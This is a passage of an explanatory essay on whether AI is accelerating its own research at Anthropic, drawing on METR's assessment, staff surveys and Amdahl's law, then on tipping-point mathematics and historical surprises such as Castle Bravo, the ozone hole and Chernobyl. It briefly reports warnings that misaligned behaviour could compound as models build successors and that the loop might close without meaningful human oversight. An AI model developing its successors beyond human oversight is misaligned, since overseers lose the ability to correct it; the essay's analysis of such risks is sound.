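Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that makes training data for automating software engineering, was much more sceptical in the same article. He said that AI models were very far from doing even fairly simple software tasks by themselves, and that automating all of AI research would be vastly harder. Results on a test called RE-Bench supported him at the time, as models did better than people in the first two hours of a research problem but then fell behind. His remark about simple software tasks is now out of date, but it is still an open question whether research is much harder to automate than writing software.

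### What Anthropic reports about itself

Most of the evidence about this distance comes from inside AI companies. Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. It also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value.

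Some of Anthropic's other self-reported results come closer to research. The company asks each new model to make the same small AI training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance, and the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the program was at the start.

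Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between the result with only the weak supervisor and the result when the strong model learns from correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

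Choosing the problem is the part of research Claude does worst. Anthropic tested this by collecting 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asking various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64 percent of cases, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. This comparison favored the models, because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher did badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

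Anthropic argues that this weakness may not matter much, since most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and brilliant new ideas are years apart. It also concedes that speeding up one part of a process moves the bottleneck to another, which computer scientists call *Amdahl's law*. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1/(1 − f + f/s) times as fast. Even if AI did 80 percent of the work instantly, the whole would be only five times as fast. Anthropic has already noticed this effect in its own work, where engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it and staff have more ideas for projects than they can pursue.

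In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its research. According to the index, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extends the trend and finds that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This projection depends on the remaining work being no harder to hand over than the work Anthropic handed over first, but companies normally begin with the easy part.

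### Why the staff's estimates are weak evidence

Employees' estimates of their own productivity have risen even faster than these measures. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. By October, users of the most capable internal model estimated around twelve times as much, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

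Such answers may not be reliable. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI agents. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had reduced the time they needed by 20 percent, but they had actually needed 19 percent more. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so we shouldn't expect the same slowdown today, but the experiment showed that people can be wrong even about whether the tools help them.

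METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey of this type in its February 2026 risk report. The sample was small, and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, so the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also objected that the company had overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Even if the twelvefold figure were accurate, it would not mean that Anthropic as a whole was progressing twelve times as fast. If AI makes 55 percent of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the other 45 percent unchanged, the whole job takes about half as long as before. People also use AI for tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that almost eliminated one type of software error at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years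 for this, but the company would hardly have assigned someone to it for that long, so it did not save four years of work.

### METR's investigation

The best evidence so far about the speed of the whole loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, studying data on training, chips and staffing, seeing test results for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. As thezvi quotes them, they would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

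Their main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that the score's growth had barely sped up.

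The result also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single leap and that the pace had otherwise not changed.

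METR's researchers had not expected such an acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints the opening of their report in German on uncutnews.ch, includes their reason. Because returns diminish and progress depends on ever more computing power, a marked acceleration would normally require a remarkable increase in some other input. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so AI assistance is the most likely explanation. They tentatively estimate that it now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

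Because they did not expect this result, they are less likely to have simply seen what they were looking for. The index still has problems, however, and they list several. It consists mainly of tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on the messier problems that make up much of real research. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. They could also be underestimating the acceleration, since some growth rates have risen further very recently and the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

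Readers cannot settle these questions from the data, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was worried about. That argument is reasonable, but the removal means that the public has to take METR's judgement on trust. METR does not accept payment for its work, but the companies it evaluates give it access to models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

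A twofold acceleration is also weak evidence about r. If a company gives all its researchers a tool that halves the time their work takes, progress speeds up once and then continues at the new pace. A loop accelerates by itself only if each better model brings a further gain. In the simple formula above, with r = 1.2, software would have to become 64 times as capable, which is six doublings, before the loop alone halved the doubling time. Unless Anthropic's software improved that much in a year, most of the acceleration probably came from handing AI work that people used to do. This source of speed must eventually run out, once a company has handed over all its work, but by then it would have reached full recursive self-improvement.

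METR looked for signs that the acceleration would soon reach a limit and found no evidence that a lack of new methods, chips or data would stop progress in the next twelve months. It is not confident in this finding, since its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the analysis of those bottlenecks from the public version. This is unfortunate because the effect of limited chips and experiments is one of the two quantities the argument about the loop depends on.

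### Anthropic's own warning line

An Anthropic policy defines a level of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In its August 2026 risk report, the company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic also gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the company's data that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

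With this much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, and "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the models it had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. After reading both the policy and her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the models appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

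A few days before METR published its findings, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document an American company must file before selling shares to the public. It warned that it might "imminently" reach the threshold in its policy. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic states in the filing that it has not found any current model to be past the threshold. It also admits that it has not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and may fail to do so in future, and that models could improve faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them.

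Such statements need careful reading, because companies list even unlikely risks in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a company about to sell shares has no reason to hide that its product is improving quickly. The admission that the company recognized the acceleration late is more informative, because it does not make the shares more attractive and METR's review supports it. If the developer learns only afterwards that its research has sped up, it cannot count on noticing the next acceleration in time.

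### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks many people have read too much into METR's results. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes two ways a technology can improve itself. In *weak recursion*, which is quite normal, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron tools to make better iron, and railways carried the materials for building more railways. In *strong recursion*, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

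Ball considers METR's study good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that these were usually specified by human researchers working towards goals set by human managers. METR's findings support him. Staff told its researchers that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting people, although there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish likewise concluded from the report that AI alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

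Ball also raises an objection about compute. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, but Anthropic's AI assistants run on *inference* compute, the power needed to use a finished model, which AI companies have increased enormously since 2025. The extra speed may come from running many more copies of Claude. This would not contradict METR, since AI would still be doing the research even if it needed expensive chips. But the feedback loop would then depend on how much Anthropic can spend, and progress might slow if the money ran short.

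His distinction is useful but less reassuring than his examples suggest. Railways never reduced the need for people to decide where the next line should go, whereas Anthropic's figures, though flawed, suggest that the human share of AI research is shrinking. Strong recursion could therefore develop gradually out of the weak kind, and we would expect to see no evidence of it, as now, until shortly before it began. Similarly, the reactor's reaction depended on the late neutrons at every value of k up to 1.0065.

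Weak recursion could also be dangerous even if it never becomes strong. Ball accepts that it might make AI improve faster over the next year than ever before, including in fields where misuse could do great damage, such as chemistry and biomedicine. But it also speeds up safety research, because AI companies use AI to monitor other AI systems and study how they work. The net effect on safety depends on whether AI accelerates capability research or safety research more, and METR's figure of about two measures only the growth in capability.

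If people did leave the loop, mistakes could grow along with capability. Anthropic warns that the rare cases of misaligned behaviour in today's models might compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. It says that capable, well-behaved models might instead find solutions that people have missed. In its amended filing, Anthropic says it does not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Yet thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as making "closing the loop" the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

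## Thresholds, and how speed alone can cross one

An operator who has let a reactor's k rise slightly above 1 can push the control rod back in, and the reaction dies down. In other systems, the change remains after its cause has gone. The simplest equation that behaves this way is

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is the speed at which it changes, and r is an outside condition (unrelated to the r of the research loop). The system rests wherever the right-hand side is zero. When r is 0, this happens at −1, 0 and 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, because corrective feedback brings x back after a small push. The state at 0 is unstable, because a small push sends x toward −1 or 1, and it marks the border between those two states.

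Suppose the system starts in the lower state while r slowly rises and then falls again:

| Condition r | Resting state x |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 |
| 0.39 | 1.16 |
| back to 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 |
| −0.39 | −1.16 |

Raising r from 0 to 0.38 moves x by only 0.37, but raising it another 0.01 moves x by 1.79. Between those two values of r is a threshold where the lower stable state meets the unstable one and both vanish, which mathematicians call a *fold*. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the system's two thresholds at plus and minus 2√3/9, or about 0.385. Lowering r back to 0.38, or even to 0, does not restore the old state. The system returns to it only when r falls below −0.385. This property is called *hysteresis*, and it means that a change reverses only after the condition that caused it has moved back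 well past the point where the change occurred.

A shallow lake can turn cloudy at one nutrient level and clear again only at a much lower one. Underwater plants hold down the mud and keep the water clear, which lets in the light they need. Nutrients from sewage and fertiliser feed algae, which cloud the water until the plants die and the mud comes loose. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of Veluwemeer, a lake in the Netherlands. Its plants collapsed around 1970, after phosphorus had risen above roughly 0.2 milligrams per litre, and did not spread widely again until the 1990s, when phosphorus had fallen to about half that level. The drop in phosphorus may not fully explain the recovery, because fishermen had also removed many of the bream that stir up the mud.

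### Three ways to tip

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can leave a stable state. In *bifurcation-induced tipping*, a condition passes a threshold at which the state disappears, as in the lake. In *noise-induced tipping*, the state still exists, but a random shock pushes the system out of it. In *rate-induced tipping*, the condition changes too fast for the system to follow, although every value it passes through would be safe if reached slowly.

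These causes can combine. In the fold equation with r at 0, a shock has to raise x by 1 to push the system over the border. When r is 0.3, a shock of 0.45 is enough, and when r is 0.38, a shock of about 0.11 is enough. A system exposed to random shocks may therefore tip before it reaches its threshold. As Ashwin and colleagues recount, the climate scientist Alfonso Sutera added random weather to a simple climate model and found that it jumped between a warm and a cold state about every 100,000 years. That matched the average interval between ice ages in the real record, but random jumps did not explain why the ice ages came so regularly.

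### When speed is the danger

Rate-induced tipping is the most exact sense in which speed itself can be dangerous. Ashwin and colleagues illustrate it with an equation that, with the letters changed, reads

dx/dt = (x + s)² − m

where m is a fixed positive number and s is the outside condition. For any fixed s, the system has a stable state at x = −s − √m and an unstable one at x = −s + √m. The distance between them is always the same, so no value of s is a threshold. But if s rises at a rate v, the stable state moves down at the same rate and the system has to follow it. A square is never negative, so x can never fall faster than m. If v is greater than m, the stable state moves away faster than the system can possibly follow.

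To see what happens at lower speeds, let y = x + s, which measures the system's position relative to the moving midpoint between the two states. Then

dy/dt = y² − m + v

This has a stable resting value of −√(m − v) if v is below m, and no resting value at all if v is above m. With m = 1 and the system starting at rest, the results are:

| Rate v | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Follows the stable state, 0.29 behind |
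| 0.99 | Follows it, 0.90 behind |
| 1.01 | Runs away after about 30 units of time |
| 2 | Runs away after about 2.4 units of time |

An inspector who tested values of s one at a time, letting the system settle after each change, would find them all safe. At a rate of 1.01, the system takes 30 time units to run away, and the inspector would see nothing alarming for most of that time. The critical rate also depends on where the system starts. If an earlier disturbance has left y at 0.5, the system can keep up only with rates below 0.75.

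The size of the change matters as well as its speed. With m = 1, a sudden jump in s of less than 2 does no lasting harm, because it leaves the system on the safe side of the unstable state. Even if s rises at twice the critical rate, the system recovers as long as the rise stops before it totals about 3.1. In this model, a pause can prevent lasting harm even after the condition has been changing too fast for a while, because the stable state stops moving and the system catches up with it.

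How fast is too fast depends on the system. In a simpler model by Ashwin and colleagues, the system lags behind its stable state by the speed of that state divided by the system's recovery rate. If a system closes 10 percent of the gap per year and its stable state moves by 3 units per year, it ends up 30 units behind. It tips if the border is closer than that. Because a small change in the outside condition can move the stable state a long way, Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2023), in *Rate-Induced Tipping*, warn that tipping can occur even when the condition changes much more slowly than the system recovers.

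### Evidence from nature

Some nerve cells have a critical rate. According to Wieczorek and colleagues, they can adjust to a very high voltage if it rises slowly, but fire if it rises fast enough. Firing is harmless and the cell soon returns to rest, so a system that tips because of speed does not always stay in its new state.

The examples from ecology and climate are more worrying but rest mainly on models. Wieczorek and colleagues list studies in which peatlands suddenly release their carbon if the air warms too quickly, and others in which the Atlantic circulation that carries heat north depends on how fast fresh water enters the ocean. In *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems*, Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues (2023) describe models of coral reefs in which slow warming gives corals time to evolve heat tolerance, whereas fast warming can make the reefs decline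 even if the final temperature is the same. They suggest that forests now dying of drought might have survived if the climate had dried over centuries, since tougher species would have had time to move in. But they say that nobody has explicitly tested forests for rate-induced transitions.

In a simple model of the Earth's temperature, the difference between a safe and a dangerous rate of change is small. Fang and colleagues rerun a calculation by Ashwin and colleagues in which the climate follows its moving stable state at a rate of 0.16 but breaks away from it at 0.18. The critical rate is about 0.175. One of the model's stable states is near −300 kelvin, which is physically impossible, so the calculation demonstrates the mechanism but cannot serve as a forecast.

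Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *When to Expect Rate-Induced Tipping in Natural and Human Systems*, say that researchers rarely consider that the rate of change alone could cause tipping. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) points out that most earlier studies used models with very few variables. There may be more cases of rate-induced tipping in nature than researchers have found, but for now the mathematical evidence is much stronger than the observational evidence.

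### Crossing a threshold and coming back

A quick reversal can also save a system, because the system takes time to leave its old state after r passes the fold. If r stays at 0.39, just above the threshold, x takes more than 30 units of time to get from −1 to 1, compared with about six if r stays at 0.5. If r falls back below the threshold early enough, the system returns to its old state.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how early is early enough. If the condition rises slowly above a fold, peaks and comes down again, the system avoids tipping approximately when

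d × R × t² ≤ 16

R is the greatest distance by which the condition exceeds the threshold, and t is the time it spends above it. The constant d measures how sensitive the system is. It is the square of the rate at which the system recovers from small disturbances, divided by the remaining distance to the threshold, in the limit as that distance shrinks to zero. For the fold equation, d is 4√3, or about 6.9, so a peak 0.01 above the threshold is safe for up to about 15 units of time. Quadrupling the excess halves the safe time, so a peak 0.04 above the threshold is safe for half as long.

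Ritchie and colleagues tested the law on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. In summer, the land warms faster than the sea and draws in moist wind. The rain releases heat over the land, which strengthens the wind. This feedback fails if the land reflects too much sunlight. In the model, the land reflects a share of 0.47 today, and the monsoon shuts down if that share slowly rises past about 0.53. The monsoon recovered when the share exceeded this threshold by at most 0.02 for 11 units of time, but shut down when the excess reached 0.03 and lasted 13.3 units. The boundary between recovery and shutdown was at an excess of about 0.027 lasting 12.7 units.

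The law is less reassuring when there are random shocks, because they can tip the system even if it never reaches the threshold. If the condition passes through the danger zone too slowly relative to the strength of the shocks, tipping becomes almost certain. Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk (2026), in *Optimal Control of Nonautonomous Saddle Node Bifurcations*, prove that for the simplest fold without random shocks, a given temporary push past the threshold has exactly one critical speed. The system tips if the push unfolds more slowly than that and recovers if it unfolds faster.

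The right response therefore depends on how a system tips. If the danger comes from the rate of change, stopping is enough if it happens in time. If the condition has already passed a fold, holding it steady just gives the system time to tip, so the condition has to come back down. This would be a serious problem for a technology like the one in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, whose scale a developer can raise but never lower. Developers can switch off an AI system, but it is much harder to withdraw knowledge of how to build one or a model that people have already downloaded. To rely on a safe overshoot, they would also have to know where the threshold was and how quickly the system recovered. Systems near a fold often recover more slowly from small shocks, which may give some warning.

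### Looking for thresholds in society

The best evidence for a social threshold comes from experiments on conventions. According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Centola and colleagues found in 2018 that when a minority holding to a different convention exceeded about 25 percent of a group, the whole group adopted it. But adopting a new convention is not a catastrophe, and we can't infer a whole society's threshold from groups in an experiment.

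Yoshioka (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, fits a tipping model to a record of human behaviour, the membership of Japan's inland fishing cooperatives from 1963 to 2023. In the model, a population grows if it is above a critical size and dies out if it stays below. Yoshioka lets this critical size change over time, and the model reproduces the rise and fall in membership. Yoshioka presents this new interpretation of the data as a proof of concept, but a model with a moving threshold can fit a single rise and fall fairly easily. An ageing rural population could also have produced a similar curve.

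Two models from 2026 deal with AI directly. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) concerns health services and finds a critical type of technology. AI tools that require the whole system to change can leave it stuck with partial adoption, while tools that solve a single problem do not. The danger there is that people adopt too little. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) concerns a person's ability to adapt, z, which grows through exploration and decays without it. If e is the amount of exploration on a scale from 0 to 1, a steady level of ability above zero has to satisfy

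z^(γ−1) × (1 − z) = ρ(1 − e)/(ηe)

where η sets the speed of learning, ρ sets the speed of decay, and γ describes how strongly learning depends on existing ability. If γ is 2, the left side can never exceed one quarter. If η and ρ are also equal, no positive steady level exists once e is below 0.8, so AI assistance that reduced exploration from 0.85 to 0.75 would eventually destroy the ability altogether. This is a genuine fold, but it follows from the chosen equation. The 0.8 comes from convenient numbers, not from observing anyone.

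### The "enrichment paradox"

The most ambitious attempt is by Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They claim that human skill collapses abruptly when AI passes a critical level of capability. Their model has two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human skill and D is the share of tasks people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. K is the AI's capability, and D̄ is the average delegation in the population. In the first equation, people learn by doing tasks themselves, at a rate α, and forget at a rate β when they delegate. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning again. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (with sensitivity γ) and when others do so too (with strength δ).

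The assumptions are plausible: learning requires practice and some existing skill, and people forget what they do not use. Together they create two stable states when K is below 1, one with full skill and no delegation and one with no skill and full delegation. Paradoxically, better AI can leave people less capable by making delegation more attractive.

However, the threshold in these equations is K = 1, the point at which AI equals a fully skilled person. The paper's headline figure of about 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation and occasional AI failures. Average skill was 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. Park and colleagues attribute this to noise-induced tipping, in which random fluctuations push people into dependence before K reaches 1. The figure of 0.85 may also partly reflect the simulated people's starting skill of about 0.8, because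 delegation tends to grow when AI is better than its users. When the researchers varied other settings, the figure stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92.

The researchers chose β to match four observations, which does not test whether there is a threshold. Students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions for four sessions scored 17 percent lower in an exam without it, and doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies fell by 21 percent after 12 weeks with AI assistance. The other two observations concern satellite navigation and autopilots. The researchers calculated each β as −ln(1 − decline)/time, the standard formula for exponential decay. They acknowledge that one number can always fit one observation. Gradual forgetting with no threshold would produce the same values.

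Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. With three parameters, it accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in 102 results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But they used internet adoption in place of delegation to AI, and the first equation does not contain K, so the fit can't show that skill collapses at a critical K. Scores also differ so much between countries such as Finland and Indonesia that a model can fit well largely by getting each country's general level right. Park and colleagues accept that the data cannot establish cause and effect.

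To estimate K for real AI, the researchers divided models' scores on four tests, including a medical and a bar exam, by those of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023. The researchers treat these scores as upper bounds, and a model with that average cannot necessarily do 86 percent of a doctor's or lawyer's work. If K were actually that high, society would have passed the threshold more than three years ago.

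The paper's own equation does not support the claim that the loss is practically irreversible. The supplement gives a time of about 2,000 units to regain half of full skill from nothing with all AI removed. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8, and solving the first equation with the supplement's values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) gives about 92. Even at the constant starting rate of 0.0005 per unit of time, regaining half of full skill would take only 1,000 units, and the equation gives a much faster recovery because learning speeds up as skill returns. The dependent state is hard to leave mainly because people keep delegating everything and so never practise.

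In the model, at a K of 0.9, requiring people to do 20 percent of their tasks without AI raised their final skill by 92 percent, from 0.159 to 0.305, but they still lost most of their skill. They had to do 40 percent of their tasks without AI to keep slightly more than half of it.

Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis". The observations of students and doctors are a good reason to take skill loss seriously, even if it turns out to be gradual and reversible.

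Nobody appears to have measured a critical level or a critical rate for a society adopting a technology. A hospital group could start on a smaller scale by introducing AI to different departments at different speeds and regularly testing the staff's skills without it. If departments that ended up using AI to the same extent lost very different amounts of skill, that would be evidence that speed mattered. To test for hysteresis, the hospitals would then have to reduce AI use step by step and check whether skills returned at the same levels of use at which they had disappeared.

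## Variables that experts overlooked

A hospital can test its staff for lost skills because it already suspects that AI might erode them. Overlooked variables, by contrast, are conditions that nobody thinks to test. Physics, chemistry and engineering provide three well-documented examples, as well as one catastrophe that experts feared but correctly ruled out by calculation in advance.

### Castle Bravo

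On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, called Castle Bravo, was the country's first with solid fusion fuel. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons (equal to 6 million tons of TNT), with a likely range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

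The usual explanation concerns the lithium in the fuel. When a neutron hits a nucleus of lithium-6, the lighter form, it produces tritium, a kind of hydrogen that fuses easily. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says that only 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers are said to have treated as inert. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 too, producing tritium and leaving a neutron free to cause further reactions. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses this account as its example of an unknown effect that nuclear engineers ran into.

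The account is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, recalculated the explosion with modern programs from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with different programs. The designers did know very little about lithium-7. A paper published on the day of the test put the likelihood of one tritium-producing reaction at about a seventh of the modern value, and by July Los Alamos had a figure close to today's, mostly from measurements that already existed. But this gap in their knowledge does not explain why they were wrong by a factor of two. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the error lay elsewhere in the calculation, perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure,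 and say that the real reason may never be fully understood. Their detailed calculations are in a separate Los Alamos report, so readers of the paper have to rely mainly on the agreement between the two laboratories.

The experts certainly overlooked something, but for about 70 years most people who told the story seem to have misidentified it. If bomb designers had measured lithium-7 more carefully, they would have fixed a real weakness but not prevented the accident.

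The wind carried pulverised coral from the explosion east over inhabited atolls. The fallout covered 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. It exposed islanders, American servicemen and the 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. One of the fishermen died that September. On the atoll of Rongelap, people suffered burns and lost their hair, and many later developed thyroid disease. The Americans evacuated them after two days and let them return in 1957, but they left again in 1985 because they no longer believed the island was safe. The designers could correct their predictions for the next bomb, and public anger about the test contributed to the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests, but the people of Rongelap did not get their former life back.

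### The ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed unusually safe. They do not burn, are not very poisonous and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators from the 1930s and later in spray cans. When the British scientist James Lovelock detected them throughout the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, he wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

Their stability was the problem. Since nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, they drift up to the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that this light would break CFCs apart and release chlorine, which then destroys ozone in two steps:

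Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A trace of gas can therefore have a very large effect. This is not self-reinforcing feedback, because the number of chlorine atoms stays the same.

By the early 1980s, experts knew about the danger to the ozone layer, but their models predicted that the world would lose only a few percent of its ozone over many decades. The models included only reactions between gases and left out those that happen on clouds. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is bound up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone. In the Antarctic winter, however, the stratosphere cools below about −78 °C and thin clouds form. The two compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into atoms in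 spring. Chlorine monoxide (ClO) then becomes so concentrated that its molecules react with one another, which leads to further ozone destruction. The rate of this process rises with the square of the ClO concentration, so twice as much ClO destroys ozone about four times as fast.

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. An American satellite had also recorded the drop, but the software had marked the lowest values as probable errors, and the satellite team was still checking them.

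The ozone hole let more ultraviolet light through to the far south, and ozone also thinned by a few percent over the more populated middle latitudes. Nobody knows exactly how many skin cancers this caused. Most of the damage to the ozone layer is reversible. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had fully established the cause, and later extended its initial cuts to a near-total phase-out of CFCs. But these gases stay in the air for decades, some for about a century. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

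The world was also lucky that industry developed CFCs rather than bromine compounds, because bromine is much more destructive to ozone than chlorine. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen, who shared the chemistry prize with Molina and Rowland, argued that bromine compounds would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to respond.

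### Chernobyl

The operators of the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, believed they could always stop it by pressing the emergency button, which drove all the control rods into the core. But the button could not stop the reactor in the state they had brought it to on 26 April 1986.

The reactor used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled, the steam absorbed fewer, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water. This self-reinforcing feedback was particularly dangerous at low power. The control rods were also flawed. Each had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons, and when the rod was fully raised, a column of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. An emergency shutdown could therefore speed up the reaction at the bottom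 of the core for the first few seconds.

That night, the staff were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power had dropped far below the level planned for the test, and the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to raise it. About half a minute after the test began, they pressed the emergency shutdown button. The reaction surged past the point where delayed neutrons could slow its growth, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

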